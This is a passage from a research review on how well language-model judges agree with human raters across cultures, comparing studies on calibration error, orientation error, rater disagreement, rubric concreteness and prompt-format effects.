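| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* | Task quality; subjective rubrics | Five models | 3 people, answers about culture | Correlation 0.42; 0.21 and 0.24 | 0.47; about 0.36 |
| *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* | Four criteria | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 person, 1,238 responses | Weighted kappa 0.10–0.83 | None |

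We can compare figures within a row when the judge, the raters and the items were the same, as they were for deference and guardedness, for the two Singapore criteria, for task quality and the subjective rubrics, and for the four Igbo criteria. Care and authority also share a row, but their kappas may differ mainly because some scores were rare. CURE's four correlations are harder to compare because each quality had its own dataset.

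Figures in different rows aren't comparable. The correlation of 0.72 in CURE and the weighted kappa of 0.63 in Singapore come from different formulas, tasks and people, so they don't show that one judge is better. The 0.14 for deference and the 0.575 for individualism are even less comparable, because the first comes from judges and people rating a chatbot's manner, while the second measures how well two judges agree with each other. They don't show that judges are worse at hierarchy.

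A proper comparison would use the same judge and rater pool for all three domains, with at least a couple of hundred replies in each. It would also need several ratings of each reply to measure the human ceiling separately for hierarchy, individualism and emotion.

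## Does agreement change with the culture of the raters?

An AI judge can agree closely with raters from one community and poorly with raters from another, even when it applies the same rubric to the same kind of text. Four studies from 2026 found such gaps, some very large. It is hard to say how much of each gap comes from culture, because the responses, the language or the subject usually changed along with the raters, and each study had very few raters per community.

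### American and Chinese raters, same pictures

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by having people from two countries rate the same items. Its benchmark, VOIR DIRE, released in June 2026, has 626 pictures, each with a question that asks for an opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. The pictures come in matching pairs, one with an American subject and one with a mainland Chinese subject, such as a celebratory meal in each country. Each country has 147 pictures of food and drink, 64 of fashion and people, and 102 of architecture and symbols. An image generator made all the pictures with the same settings, so that better lighting or composition would not favour either country.

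The researchers wanted questions on which the two countries could reasonably differ. Convenience-store food is their main example, since Americans associate it with low quality and people in mainland China associate it with fresh, reliable meals. They dropped questions that didn't divide people, such as whether a navy suit was appropriate for a law firm. Early raters from both countries gave the suit top scores.

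Five American and five mainland Chinese raters then scored every picture. All ten were between 24 and 30, knew both cultures well, and spent at least ten hours a week on their own country's social media. Raters agreed well within each group (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese). The two groups' scores had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average.

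The two groups liked different pictures, but not because they were confused about what they were looking at. When asked how American or Chinese each picture was, both groups put the American and Chinese pictures on the correct sides of the scale.

In April 2026 the researchers had six models judge the pictures. Three came from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese developers (GLM-5V-Turbo, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). Each judge scored every picture under ten prompts. The table shows how many points the judges' scores were from each group's.

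| Pictures | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American subjects | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese subjects | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The judges' ratings of American pictures were slightly closer to those of the American raters. On Chinese pictures, all six judges were much closer to the Chinese raters, wherever their developers were based. Judges from Chinese developers leaned toward the Chinese raters only about 0.1 points more than the others, so choosing a judge from the raters' own country would have helped very little.

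A small check with 60 real photographs showed the same pattern, though the lean towards the Chinese raters on Chinese subjects was weaker (0.18 points, compared with 0.44 for the matching generated pictures).

### Missing low scores and a remaining tilt

Lee and colleagues trace the pattern to two failures, the first of which is a calibration error. Only 6% to 16% of the judges' scores were a 1 or a 2, depending on the judge. The American raters had scored 213 of the pictures at 2 or below, but the judges scored those pictures that low only 10% to 24% of the time.

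A judge that avoids low scores will seem to share the taste of whichever group is more generous. Suppose Americans give a picture of a convenience-store meal 1.5 and Chinese raters give it 4. A judge that gives every picture a 4 is 2.5 points from the American score and matches the Chinese score exactly. If Americans give the next picture 4 and Chinese raters give it 1.5, the same judge would appear to have American taste.

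Whether the AI judges lean toward the Chinese or the American raters depends on which pictures the researchers included. They chose many of the pictures because they expected the two groups to disagree, and the Chinese raters usually gave the higher scores on the pictures that most affected the result. The American raters scored American pictures 2.20 points higher on average than Chinese ones, while the Chinese raters scored Chinese pictures only 0.85 points higher than American ones. With more American subjects that Chinese raters dislike, the same judges could have leaned toward the American raters. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results don't show that AI judges generally apply Chinese standards.

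The second failure is an orientation error, in which the judge ranks items by a standard that the raters do not share. Lee and colleagues infer this because, when they told the judges to answer as Americans, the judges gave somewhat more low scores, but their scores for Chinese pictures stayed closer to the Chinese raters'.

This evidence for an orientation error is weaker than it looks, because the American persona left most of the calibration error in place, and that error could account for much of the remaining tilt. Even with the persona, the judges gave low scores to only 22% to 27% of the pictures that Americans had scored at 2 or below. Better evidence is that every judge's scores correlated more strongly with the Chinese raters' scores than with the Americans', which a uniform shift in scores can't explain. But no judge agreed closely with either group, and the highest weighted kappa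 was 0.27.

The tilt was concentrated in Chinese food and fashion. For Chinese food, the judges were 1.29 points closer to the Chinese raters than to the Americans, compared with 0.21 points for Chinese architecture. A judge's distances from two groups can't differ by more than the groups differ from each other, so a large tilt is possible only where the groups disagree a lot. On Chinese food they were 2.89 points apart, the widest gap in the study. The larger tilt for food therefore doesn't by itself show that the judges understand food less well than architecture.

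### Telling the judge whose taste to follow

Eight of the ten prompts gave the judge an American or Chinese persona. Some personas were a single line about nationality and others added an age and social media habits, and each was written in both English and Chinese. Only the nationality made much difference. When the persona's nationality matched the picture's country, the judges' average distance from that country's raters fell from 1.09 to 0.81 points.

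Personas worked much less well for getting an American opinion of a Chinese picture. The table gives the smallest distance across the six judges and ten prompts.

| Pictures | Best match to American raters | Best match to Chinese raters | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| American subjects | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.38 |
| Chinese subjects | 1.26 | 0.68 | 2.16 |

Each figure is the best result from 60 combinations tested on the same pictures, so the figures would probably be slightly worse on new pictures. The 1.26 came from Claude Opus 4.7 with an American persona and a prompt in Chinese. Prompt language hardly mattered overall, so Chinese probably came out best here by chance.

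Lee and colleagues also place each judge on a scale where −1 is the Chinese raters' score and +1 is the American raters' score. For Chinese pictures, the average across all ten prompts was −0.35, and American personas raised it to −0.20. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching +0.13.

In May the researchers showed the AI judges how people had rated other pictures. Each prompt began with five rated pictures, one for each score from 1 to 5. The ratings came from either American or Chinese raters, and the pictures showed either American or Chinese subjects.

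Adding sample ratings made the results slightly worse. On Chinese pictures, the share of 1s and 2s stayed at 11% to 13%, while the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points. The position on the scale moved from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44, further from the Americans. It differed by at most 0.04 between samples from American raters and samples from Chinese raters, so the judges evidently didn't pick up a group's standard from them. The samples also undid part of the effect of the American personas, and Llama 4 Scout went back below the midpoint.

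A person might also struggle to learn a standard from only five ratings. The result is evidence against an easy fix that many developers would try first, but a judge given hundreds of ratings from one group might do much better.

### One rubric in five African communities

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) reported on a single task in five communities: Luo and Kikuyu in Kenya, Hausa in Nigeria, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. Seven language models had written 199 illustrated stories, about 40 per community, in which someone with diabetes changes their habits. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the rest were in English.

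Nineteen people rated the stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural alignment, or how well a story fitted life there. Five AI judges (GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5) used the same rubric. The judges received no examples from the communities, and the researchers averaged each judge's scores over three runs.

The table shows the judges' results alongside the raters' own agreement. The raters' reliability sets the highest possible correlation. The last column is the judges' average score minus the raters'.

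| Community | Raters | Reliability of one rater | Highest possible correlation | Judges' correlations with raters | Judges' scores compared with raters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
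| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

Luo and AmaXhosa raters agreed among themselves equally well, with a single-rater reliability of 0.63 in both communities. Yet the AI judges' correlations with human ratings averaged 0.87 for Luo and 0.31 for AmaXhosa. Having only two AmaXhosa raters makes their average noisier, but this explains little of the gap, because perfectly reliable ratings would raise the AmaXhosa correlation only to about 0.36.

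The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. With 40 stories, the 95% confidence interval is about 0 to 0.57 for a correlation of 0.31, and 0.77 to 0.93 for a correlation of 0.87. However, the difference between AmaXhosa and Kikuyu could easily be due to chance.

Both AmaXhosa raters were women in their late twenties, so the judges' disagreement with them may not extend to AmaXhosa readers in general. The raters' comments suggest what the judges might have missed. One said a story could have come from any culture. The other noticed a story had turned *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, into a food. A judge that gives credit for every local word would score such a story too highly.

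Matching averages can hide poor agreement on individual stories. GPT-5.5's average score for the AmaXhosa stories was exactly the same as the raters', but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with theirs, so the two often ranked the stories differently.

Xichangana had the reverse problem. The raters agreed that the stories were poor, giving them an average score of 24.5 with a standard deviation of only 4.5. Their low reliability of 0.33 makes them look divided, but such a narrow range of scores lowers reliability. The judges gave the same stories scores in the 60s. A publisher that relied on the judges and accepted anything above 50 would have accepted stories that Mozambican readers had found clearly inadequate.

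Some of the raters' objections were about language. One rater considered the stories' frequent use of the gerund typical of Brazilian Portuguese. Other objections were about manners. For example, a rater called it disrespectful for a character to wear a hat during a hospital consultation. Because only the Xichangana stories were in Portuguese, the study can't show whether the judges misjudged the culture or the variety of Portuguese.

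Subtracting 40 points from every score would fix the Xichangana average but make the Kikuyu scores much worse, since Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 were already about 15 points too harsh on the Kikuyu stories. A correction for each country wouldn't work either, because Luo and Kikuyu are both Kenyan communities with stories in English, and the same five judges did much better on one than on the other.

### Correct facts, wrong connotations

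A single score doesn't show which mistakes a judge overlooks, so *JuICE*, from May 2026, has people mark specific mistakes. It contains 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that language models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language.

Two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked the cultural and linguistic errors in each response. The dataset kept only the 7,470 errors that all the people who checked them agreed on. The researchers distinguish "thin" errors, such as bad grammar or a wrong fact, from "thick" ones, which depend on what something means to people in that culture. The table shows four kinds of cultural error and the share of each that the six best judges found.

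| Kind of error | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy (a wrong fact) | An Indonesian university offers a degree that it doesn't have | 38–69% |
| Connotation (the wrong associations) | Jasmine stands for peace in a story set in Indonesia, where a sudden scent of it suggests spirits and death | 25–55% |
| Specificity (too broad or too narrow) | A response equates "religious activities" in Indonesia with Islamic study | 28–47% |
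| Missing context | A list of Indonesia's religions leaves out Catholicism and Confucianism | 19–31% |

The judges found factual errors most often and missing context least often. The percentages are approximate because a model sorted the errors into categories. In a sample of 191 errors, the model agreed with people (kappa 0.56) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.59).

Checking facts separately wouldn't solve this. The researchers also tested a method that extracts cultural claims from a response and searches the web for supporting evidence. In 2,122 sentences, it found support for a claim even though native speakers had marked an error. One response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief, but used it as if it were mainly about funerals.

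Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge overall, with an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the listed errors, and 46% of the passages it marked matched a listed error. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44.

These scores may be too low, because the list of errors is incomplete. If a judge marks a real error that nobody else noticed, that counts as a false alarm. While the researchers were building the dataset, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 marked errors, and the people who checked them accepted about 84% to 93%, so many of the judges' "false alarms" may be real errors. But people may accept a supposed error too readily once a model has explained it.

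But the list may favour judges related to the two models that helped write it. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, no judge found more than 48% of them.

Results also varied by country. Across 14 models, the average F1 was 0.21 for American responses and 0.42 for Bangladeshi responses in Bengali. Language models are unlikely to know Bangladesh better than the United States, so the gap probably reflects differences in the errors rather than in the judges' knowledge of each culture. The Bengali responses had 1,734 errors to find, compared with 661 in the American responses. Most of the errors that people marked in the Bengali responses were thin, while 70% of those marked in the American responses were thick.

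Americans also agreed less with each other about what counted as an error. A second American confirmed 64% of the errors the first had marked, compared with 87% in Bengali. The human ceiling was therefore lower for the United States too.

The researchers then gave judges definitions and examples of each kind of error. Gemma 4 31B found 39% of the listed errors, up from 34%, and improved more on thick errors than on thin ones. But it also marked more passages that weren't on the list, and its F1 barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.44. With the guidance, the share of thick cultural errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash found rose by 10 to 12 percentage points on average, but their F1 fell slightly. When Gemma 4 31B received examples of thin errors only, it found fewer errors in four of the five thick categories. A rubric can thus direct a judge's attention to connotation and missing context,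 which is more useful when a person will review what the judge marks than when its verdict is final.

The October 2026 paper *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* reports a sharper contrast within one community. Models explained points of Igbo culture, such as what it means when a kola nut breaks into five parts, in two to four sentences. The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025, and the only human rater was a linguist and native speaker. The table shows what each of the four criteria measures, with scores from 0 to 2.

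| Criterion | What it measures | Weighted kappa | Linguist's average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | Fluency and grammar | 0.83 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Whether the answer suits the context | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Epistemic fidelity | Whether the answer is factually and culturally accurate | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Representational richness | Depth and nuance of the cultural content | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

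The judge's ratings agreed with the linguist's on whether an answer was fluent, but not on whether it was true. Gemini 2.0 Flash was probably a poor choice for judging truth. When it answered the questions itself, the linguist rated only 26% of its explanations fully accurate, and a judge can't reliably reject wrong explanations when it lacks the correct information.

Both the high and the low figures call for some caution. Several of the models broke down when writing in Igbo and kept repeating the same words, so many of the fluency judgments were very easy. The two lowest figures, for accuracy and richness, aren't independent, because the linguist gave every answer the same score on both. Pragmatic proficiency may not be a separate judgment from linguistic quality, since the linguist's average for it is almost exactly half the average for linguistic quality in each of the seven models that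 the judge scored. The four criteria may therefore contain only two judgments, one about language and one about knowledge.

### Subject and culture together

These results make it hard to call any judge good or bad at a culture as a whole. The Igbo judge was reliable on grammar but not on cultural truth, even for the same answers. The judges in Lee and colleagues' study were fairly close to American raters on American pictures but far from them on Chinese pictures. The diabetes stories show that a good result on a subject in one community does not carry over to another. To know whether a judge is suitable for evaluating advice about authority in Kikuyu families, for example, a developer would have to test it on that subject with Kikuyu raters.

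Cultural material doesn't always lower agreement, though. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, judges agreed with people on whether an answer was correct about as well as people agreed with one another (kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.80). A riddle has an accepted solution, so the judge mostly has to compare the answer with it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* is consistent with this, since its judges came closer to the human ceiling on task quality than on subjective rubrics.

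Even with riddles, the AI judges' agreement with human raters ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. The human raters' agreement with one another varied about as widely, from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda. The judges also accepted 7% to 9% of the answers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that the human raters had rejected, so a strong model's wrong answers may be harder to catch.

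None of the four main studies reports agreement separately for hierarchy, individualism or emotional expression. Ochieng and colleagues came closest, because their raters could mark a passage as about social rank or which emotions people show. But the raters and judges gave each story only one overall score. The judges in the four studies date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, especially where the problem is missing knowledge.

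The most serious weakness the studies share is how few raters they used. Lee and colleagues had five per country, Ochieng and colleagues had two to six per community, and the Igbo study had one. *JuICE* had 44 in total, but only two native speakers marked each response. If a community is split 60 to 40 over a picture, most of a random panel of five will side with the minority about 32% of the time.

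Real panels aren't random samples, so the true risk may be higher. Most of the Korean raters in *JuICE* were women under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi raters were men. The strong agreement within Lee and colleagues' two groups may be partly because all ten raters were in their twenties or 30 and came from university-linked social media groups. Older Americans or Chinese people might have given quite different scores, and a judge that failed to match these ten raters might match the older ones better.

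## Is the gap due to the judge, the raters or the measurement?

Low measured agreement between an AI judge and human raters can have at least four causes. More than one can apply at once, but each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The judge applies another standard (orientation error) | It ranks responses differently from people, and rescaling its scores doesn't help |
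| The judge misuses the scale (calibration error) | It ranks responses much as people do, and rescaling closes most of the gap |
| People disagree | They agree with one another no better than the judge agrees with them |
| The comparison is unfair | The gap changes when we change the reference or the answer options |

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, from Microsoft Research, is the main attempt to separate these explanations. It covers 42 judges, including 27 trained versions of three open models, and two sets of questions and answers from India. Three people rated each of the 1,182 answers in the everyday set, which covers health, money and daily life in eight languages. The other set has 2,430 answers to health questions in three languages. The training results below come from 405 of those answers.

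Only five of the 42 judges scored the everyday set: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The main results depend on these five because no other set has separate ratings from each person.

The everyday set has three rubrics. Task quality covers whether the answer does what the question requires, which a rater can check. Linguistic acceptability covers whether a native speaker would find the answer grammatical and natural. The hallucinations rubric records, as yes or no, whether the answer contains unsupported content.

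### The same reference for judges and people

On task quality, the judges agreed with individual raters less than the raters agreed with each other, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.47. The judges' average correlation with the mean of the three human ratings was higher, at 0.52, but only because an average is easier to match than one person's rating, as in the study of managerial advice.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers held out one rater and averaged the other two raters' ratings. They compared the held-out rater and each judge with that average, and repeated this with each of the three raters held out in turn.

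Many validations compare a judge with a human consensus but don't compare individual raters with a similar consensus. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared its judge with the consensus of three raters, but compared the raters with one another in pairs. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that well-prompted judges match or exceed the human ceiling in subjective domains. Where that work compared judges with a human consensus, the conclusion holds only if the work also compared individual people with a similar consensus.

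Answer options can also make a comparison unfair. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that raters often have to choose one label when they find two reasonable. Suppose that ten people and a judge all think a piece of advice could reasonably be called either appropriate or inappropriate. If seven of the people choose "appropriate" and the other three choose "inappropriate", as the judge does, the judge agrees with only 30% of the people even though they all hold the same view.

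Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every label they find reasonable. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method.

### Direction and spread

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* treats each set of scores as an arrow. Suppose a person scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and a judge scores them 2, 1 and 3. Both averages are 2, so the person's scores differ from the average by (−1, 0, 1) and the judge's by (0, −1, 1). The cosine of the angle between these two arrows is:

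$$\cos\theta = \frac{(-1)(0) + (0)(-1) + (1)(1)}{\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

The angle is therefore 60°. Its cosine equals the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, so perfect agreement gives 0° and unrelated scores give about 90°. A judge that ranked everything backwards would also get 0°, so we need to check the sign of the correlation too.

A calibration error can change the length of a judge's arrow but not its direction, while an orientation error changes the direction. For example, a judge that scores the three responses 3, 3.5 and 4 is too generous and uses too little of the scale. Its arrow points in the same direction as the person's but is half as long.

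### What the three-way comparison found

The researchers reported three correlations for each rubric: between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people.

| Rubric | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge's share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 66% |

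On the last two rubrics, judges agreed with one another about as much as human raters did, but they agreed much less with the human raters. Measuring only the agreement among judges would not have revealed this gap.

Human disagreement lowers all these figures, but it doesn't explain the gap. If judges and people shared one standard, we would expect a correlation of 0.50 for task quality and 0.36 for each of the other rubrics, using the earlier formula for unreliable ratings with the other two correlations as the reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlations by these expected values gives an estimated correlation between the judges' shared standard and the people's of 0.83 for task quality, 0.58 for linguistic acceptability and 0.67 for hallucinations.

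Misuse of the scale doesn't explain the gap either. The judges' scores were less spread out than people's on every rubric, but most of all on task quality, where agreement was best. Stretching each judge's scores to match the distribution of human scores changed the angles by at most 0.13°. However, stretching can't separate responses that a judge scored the same, so it wouldn't fix a judge that almost never gives low scores, like those in Lee and colleagues' picture study.

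The gap varied by language. The correlation between two judges exceeded the correlation between a judge and a person by 0.23 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu. Each language had 60 to 300 answers, so some of this variation is due to chance.

The evidence for an orientation error is therefore fairly strong for these five judges and two rubrics, but weaker for judges in general. The study covers one country, no answer had more than three separate human ratings, and GPT-4 is an old model. None of the rubrics covers a value domain, so the results can't show whether judges have a different standard for hierarchy or emotional expression.

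### Adding judges and training them

If each judge made its own random errors, averaging enough judges would remove them. The researchers averaged up to five judges and extrapolated to an unlimited number. The table shows angles from the average of two human ratings, so a smaller angle means closer agreement. The last column is calculated from the agreement between people, assuming the raters are interchangeable.

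| Rubric | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges | One person | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° | 36.7° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° | 43.5° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° | 43.1° |

On task quality, two judges were enough to outperform one person. On the other rubrics, even an unlimited panel of similar judges would do slightly worse than one person. Adding judges cancels out their random errors, but the average moves towards the standard the judges share. For linguistic acceptability, an unlimited panel of judges would correlate at 0.40 with the two-person average, compared with 0.73 for an unlimited panel of people.

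The researchers also trained three open models on the health questions, using 5,683 human labels and, in some versions, human choices between pairs of answers. Before training, the judges' scores were about a third as spread out as people's, and afterwards they were slightly more spread out. But the angle stayed between 87° and 88°, close to what unrelated scores would give. At most 3.5% of the change in the scores, measured by squared size, was in the direction of the human ratings. Showing one model a few human-rated examples with each new answer raised its correlation with people from 0.11 to 0.18, still very low.

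These training results are hard to interpret because the health set merges 15 people's ratings without recording who gave which, so we can't calculate how well the raters agreed. If their ratings were mostly noise, no judge could have matched them, however well it was trained.

Training does help on other data. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four judges on about 37,500 pairs of responses, and the judges' agreement with the reference labels on new pairs rose by 1.6 to 9.2 percentage points. Some of those labels came from AI systems or benchmarks rather than people, so this shows that training can change a judge's standard, but not that it always brings the judge closer to people.

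### Noticing and weighing

A judge with a different standard may miss something people care about, or notice it and give it little weight. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* can't distinguish these two cases. One of its examples is a question from a woman who had a Caesarean and hopes for a vaginal birth next time. The researchers say that judges rewarded medical completeness, while people also wanted the answer to reassure her before it listed the risks.

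Cao and colleagues tried to determine whether judges disagree because they notice different qualities in the responses or because they weigh the same qualities differently. They had 21 judges choose the better response in 50,013 pairs, then separately compare the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which of two home workout plans was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific, and nearly all found the other more insightful. Seven people showed the same pattern on 23 selected pairs.

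The 86% is probably too high for attributes in general. It leaves out two judges that strongly favoured one position, and counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same definite answer when the order of the responses was swapped. This removes many close calls.

The team then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and changed only the weights given to the attributes to fit the reference labels. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66% to 72%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the original gap therefore came from how the judges weighted the attributes. In the manager example, a judge and a rater in country B might both rate the advice as honest but embarrassing for the manager, and differ only on whether the honesty or the embarrassment matters more.

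### When the rubric leaves a question open

In a small but clear case from the Thai bar exam, disagreement among the human raters explains a low agreement score. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three trained examiners and 26 AI judges the same 15 exam answers, with the same official grading rules and model answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three AI judges the researchers studied most closely.

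On ten of the answers, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. The whole difference came from five answers to one question. Some of these reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law, and the grading rules didn't cover this case. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 judges, 22 scored them in or near the 6-to-8 range, and none consistently gave them 1 or 2.

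The higher alpha doesn't mean that the judges were better graders. Their scores matched one of two defensible readings of the rules, and an examiner with the other reading would find all 26 too lenient. Two of the three examiners shared the judges' reading, so the judges weren't applying a standard that people don't use. Because the study had only one disputed question and one dissenting examiner, it can't show how often this happens.

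In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), AI judges and three people scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. Here too, the AI judges agreed with one another far more than the people did. The people's chance-corrected agreement was low, but their scores on a five-point scale were within one point of each other 87% to 91% of the time. The low agreement may therefore partly reflect a narrow range of scores.

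### Do judges do well when a criterion is concrete?

Agreement may vary because judges do better when a criterion is concrete or checkable, as the comparison of value domains suggested. The results for task quality and the ten undisputed exam answers fit this explanation. So does *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), in which judges applied three well-defined technical criteria. The judges' kappa with five experts' combined labels was 0.77 to 0.84. Combined labels are easier to match, but kappa with each expert was also high, at 0.66 to 0.88.

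The most relevant support comes from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, because its subject involves values. Six people and an AI judge decided whether responses broke specific written rules. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and individual people, close to the 0.76 between people. Evidently, a judge and people can agree well on a value-laden subject when the rubric states what counts as a violation.

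Other results fit less well. Judges reached only 66% of the human level on hallucinations, even though whether an answer contains unsupported content is a factual question. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* classifies the hallucination rubric as subjective, which leaves task quality as its only checkable rubric. The Igbo judge in the previous section also did badly on factual accuracy, and a judge can check a fact only if it knows it or can look it up.

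Cao and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against the explanation than they seem. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, but agreed on which was more harmful 92% of the time. Accuracy often decides the winner, so judges that choose different winners will often disagree about accuracy too. The figures also measure agreement between judges, not between judges and people.

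Verbosity is an apparent counterexample because anyone can count words. Contreras found that judges' verbosity ratings of 25 models correlated at 0.87 with the models' average word counts, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Noise in the people's ratings may explain most of this difference, rather than people considering something other than word count. Their average ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so their correlation with anything could hardly exceed 0.56. Correcting for this raises 0.44 to about 0.79.

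Judges might do better on concrete rubrics because people agree more on them or because the responses differ more in quality, rather than because the rubrics are concrete. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that judges' ratings matched people's average ratings less well when people disagreed or when the responses were similar in quality. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, judges did worse on the two less checkable rubrics even relative to how much people agreed with each other, so human disagreement can't be the whole explanation there.

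The evidence best supports the claim that judges tend to agree with people when the rubric states the standard and the judge has the information to apply it. This could explain differences between value domains if researchers write more concrete rubrics for some domains than for others. Contreras's low figure for deference and high figure for guardedness are consistent with this explanation, but Contreras treats the ordering of the five traits as descriptive only.

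To test whether rubric wording causes the differences between domains, researchers could write a concrete rubric and an open one for each domain. For hierarchy, the concrete one might be "advises the employee to raise the error privately" and the open one "shows appropriate respect for the manager". If the differences disappeared with the concrete rubrics, the wording would be the likely cause. If they remained, the judge's standards or knowledge would be a better explanation.

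However, making a rubric concrete doesn't settle whose standard is right. A judge could apply country B's rubric perfectly and agree closely with everyone who used it, while raters in country A rejected the rubric itself.

### Can a judge's lean come from the question format?

Researchers often describe a model as leaning towards a culture because of how it answers questions about values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such a lean persists when the questions are asked differently in ways that shouldn't matter. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

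Another of their experiments is closer to what a judge does. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters into two versions, one for each end of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then rated 100 pairs of letters per dimension. The researchers varied whether the models compared the letters or rated them separately, the number of points on the scale, the role in the prompt (hiring manager, applicant or career coach), and whether the models had to give reasons first. The table shows which changes significantly shifted the ratings (p < 0.01).

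| Dimension | Comparing or rating separately | Points on the scale | Role | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Individualism | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indulgence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long-term orientation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ratings of power distance were the steadiest of the six dimensions, so format doesn't affect all value domains equally. This doesn't show that models judge hierarchy well, because their ratings would also be steady if the two versions of each letter barely differed in power distance, and no human raters checked how much they differed.

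Leaving out a neutral option can even create a preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in one country and saving lives in another, it favoured some countries. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, the model chose it every time. Likewise, a judge that must name a winner may appear to favour one culture's advice when it would have declared a tie if allowed.

Khan and colleagues also found that a country's or a model's position on one or two Hofstede dimensions poorly predicted which countries it resembled on all six. So a lean toward individualism is weak evidence of where a country or model stands on hierarchy.

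Later studies suggest that models' leans are partly systematic. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used ten survey questions to place models on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries. Yet with a neutral prompt, all ten models that answered enough questions fell in the self-expression half of the map.

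Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated that noise exceeded signal, which they defined as the difference between models, in 42% of combinations of model and question. The signal would be close to zero by this measure even if every model had the same strong lean. The 42% figure therefore means that we often can't tell the models apart, but they could still share a lean.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 20 models and scenarios that offered two legitimate choices. Changing the framing shifted scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. "Model X leans further towards self-expression than model Y" is therefore a safer claim than "model X scores 70% on self-expression".

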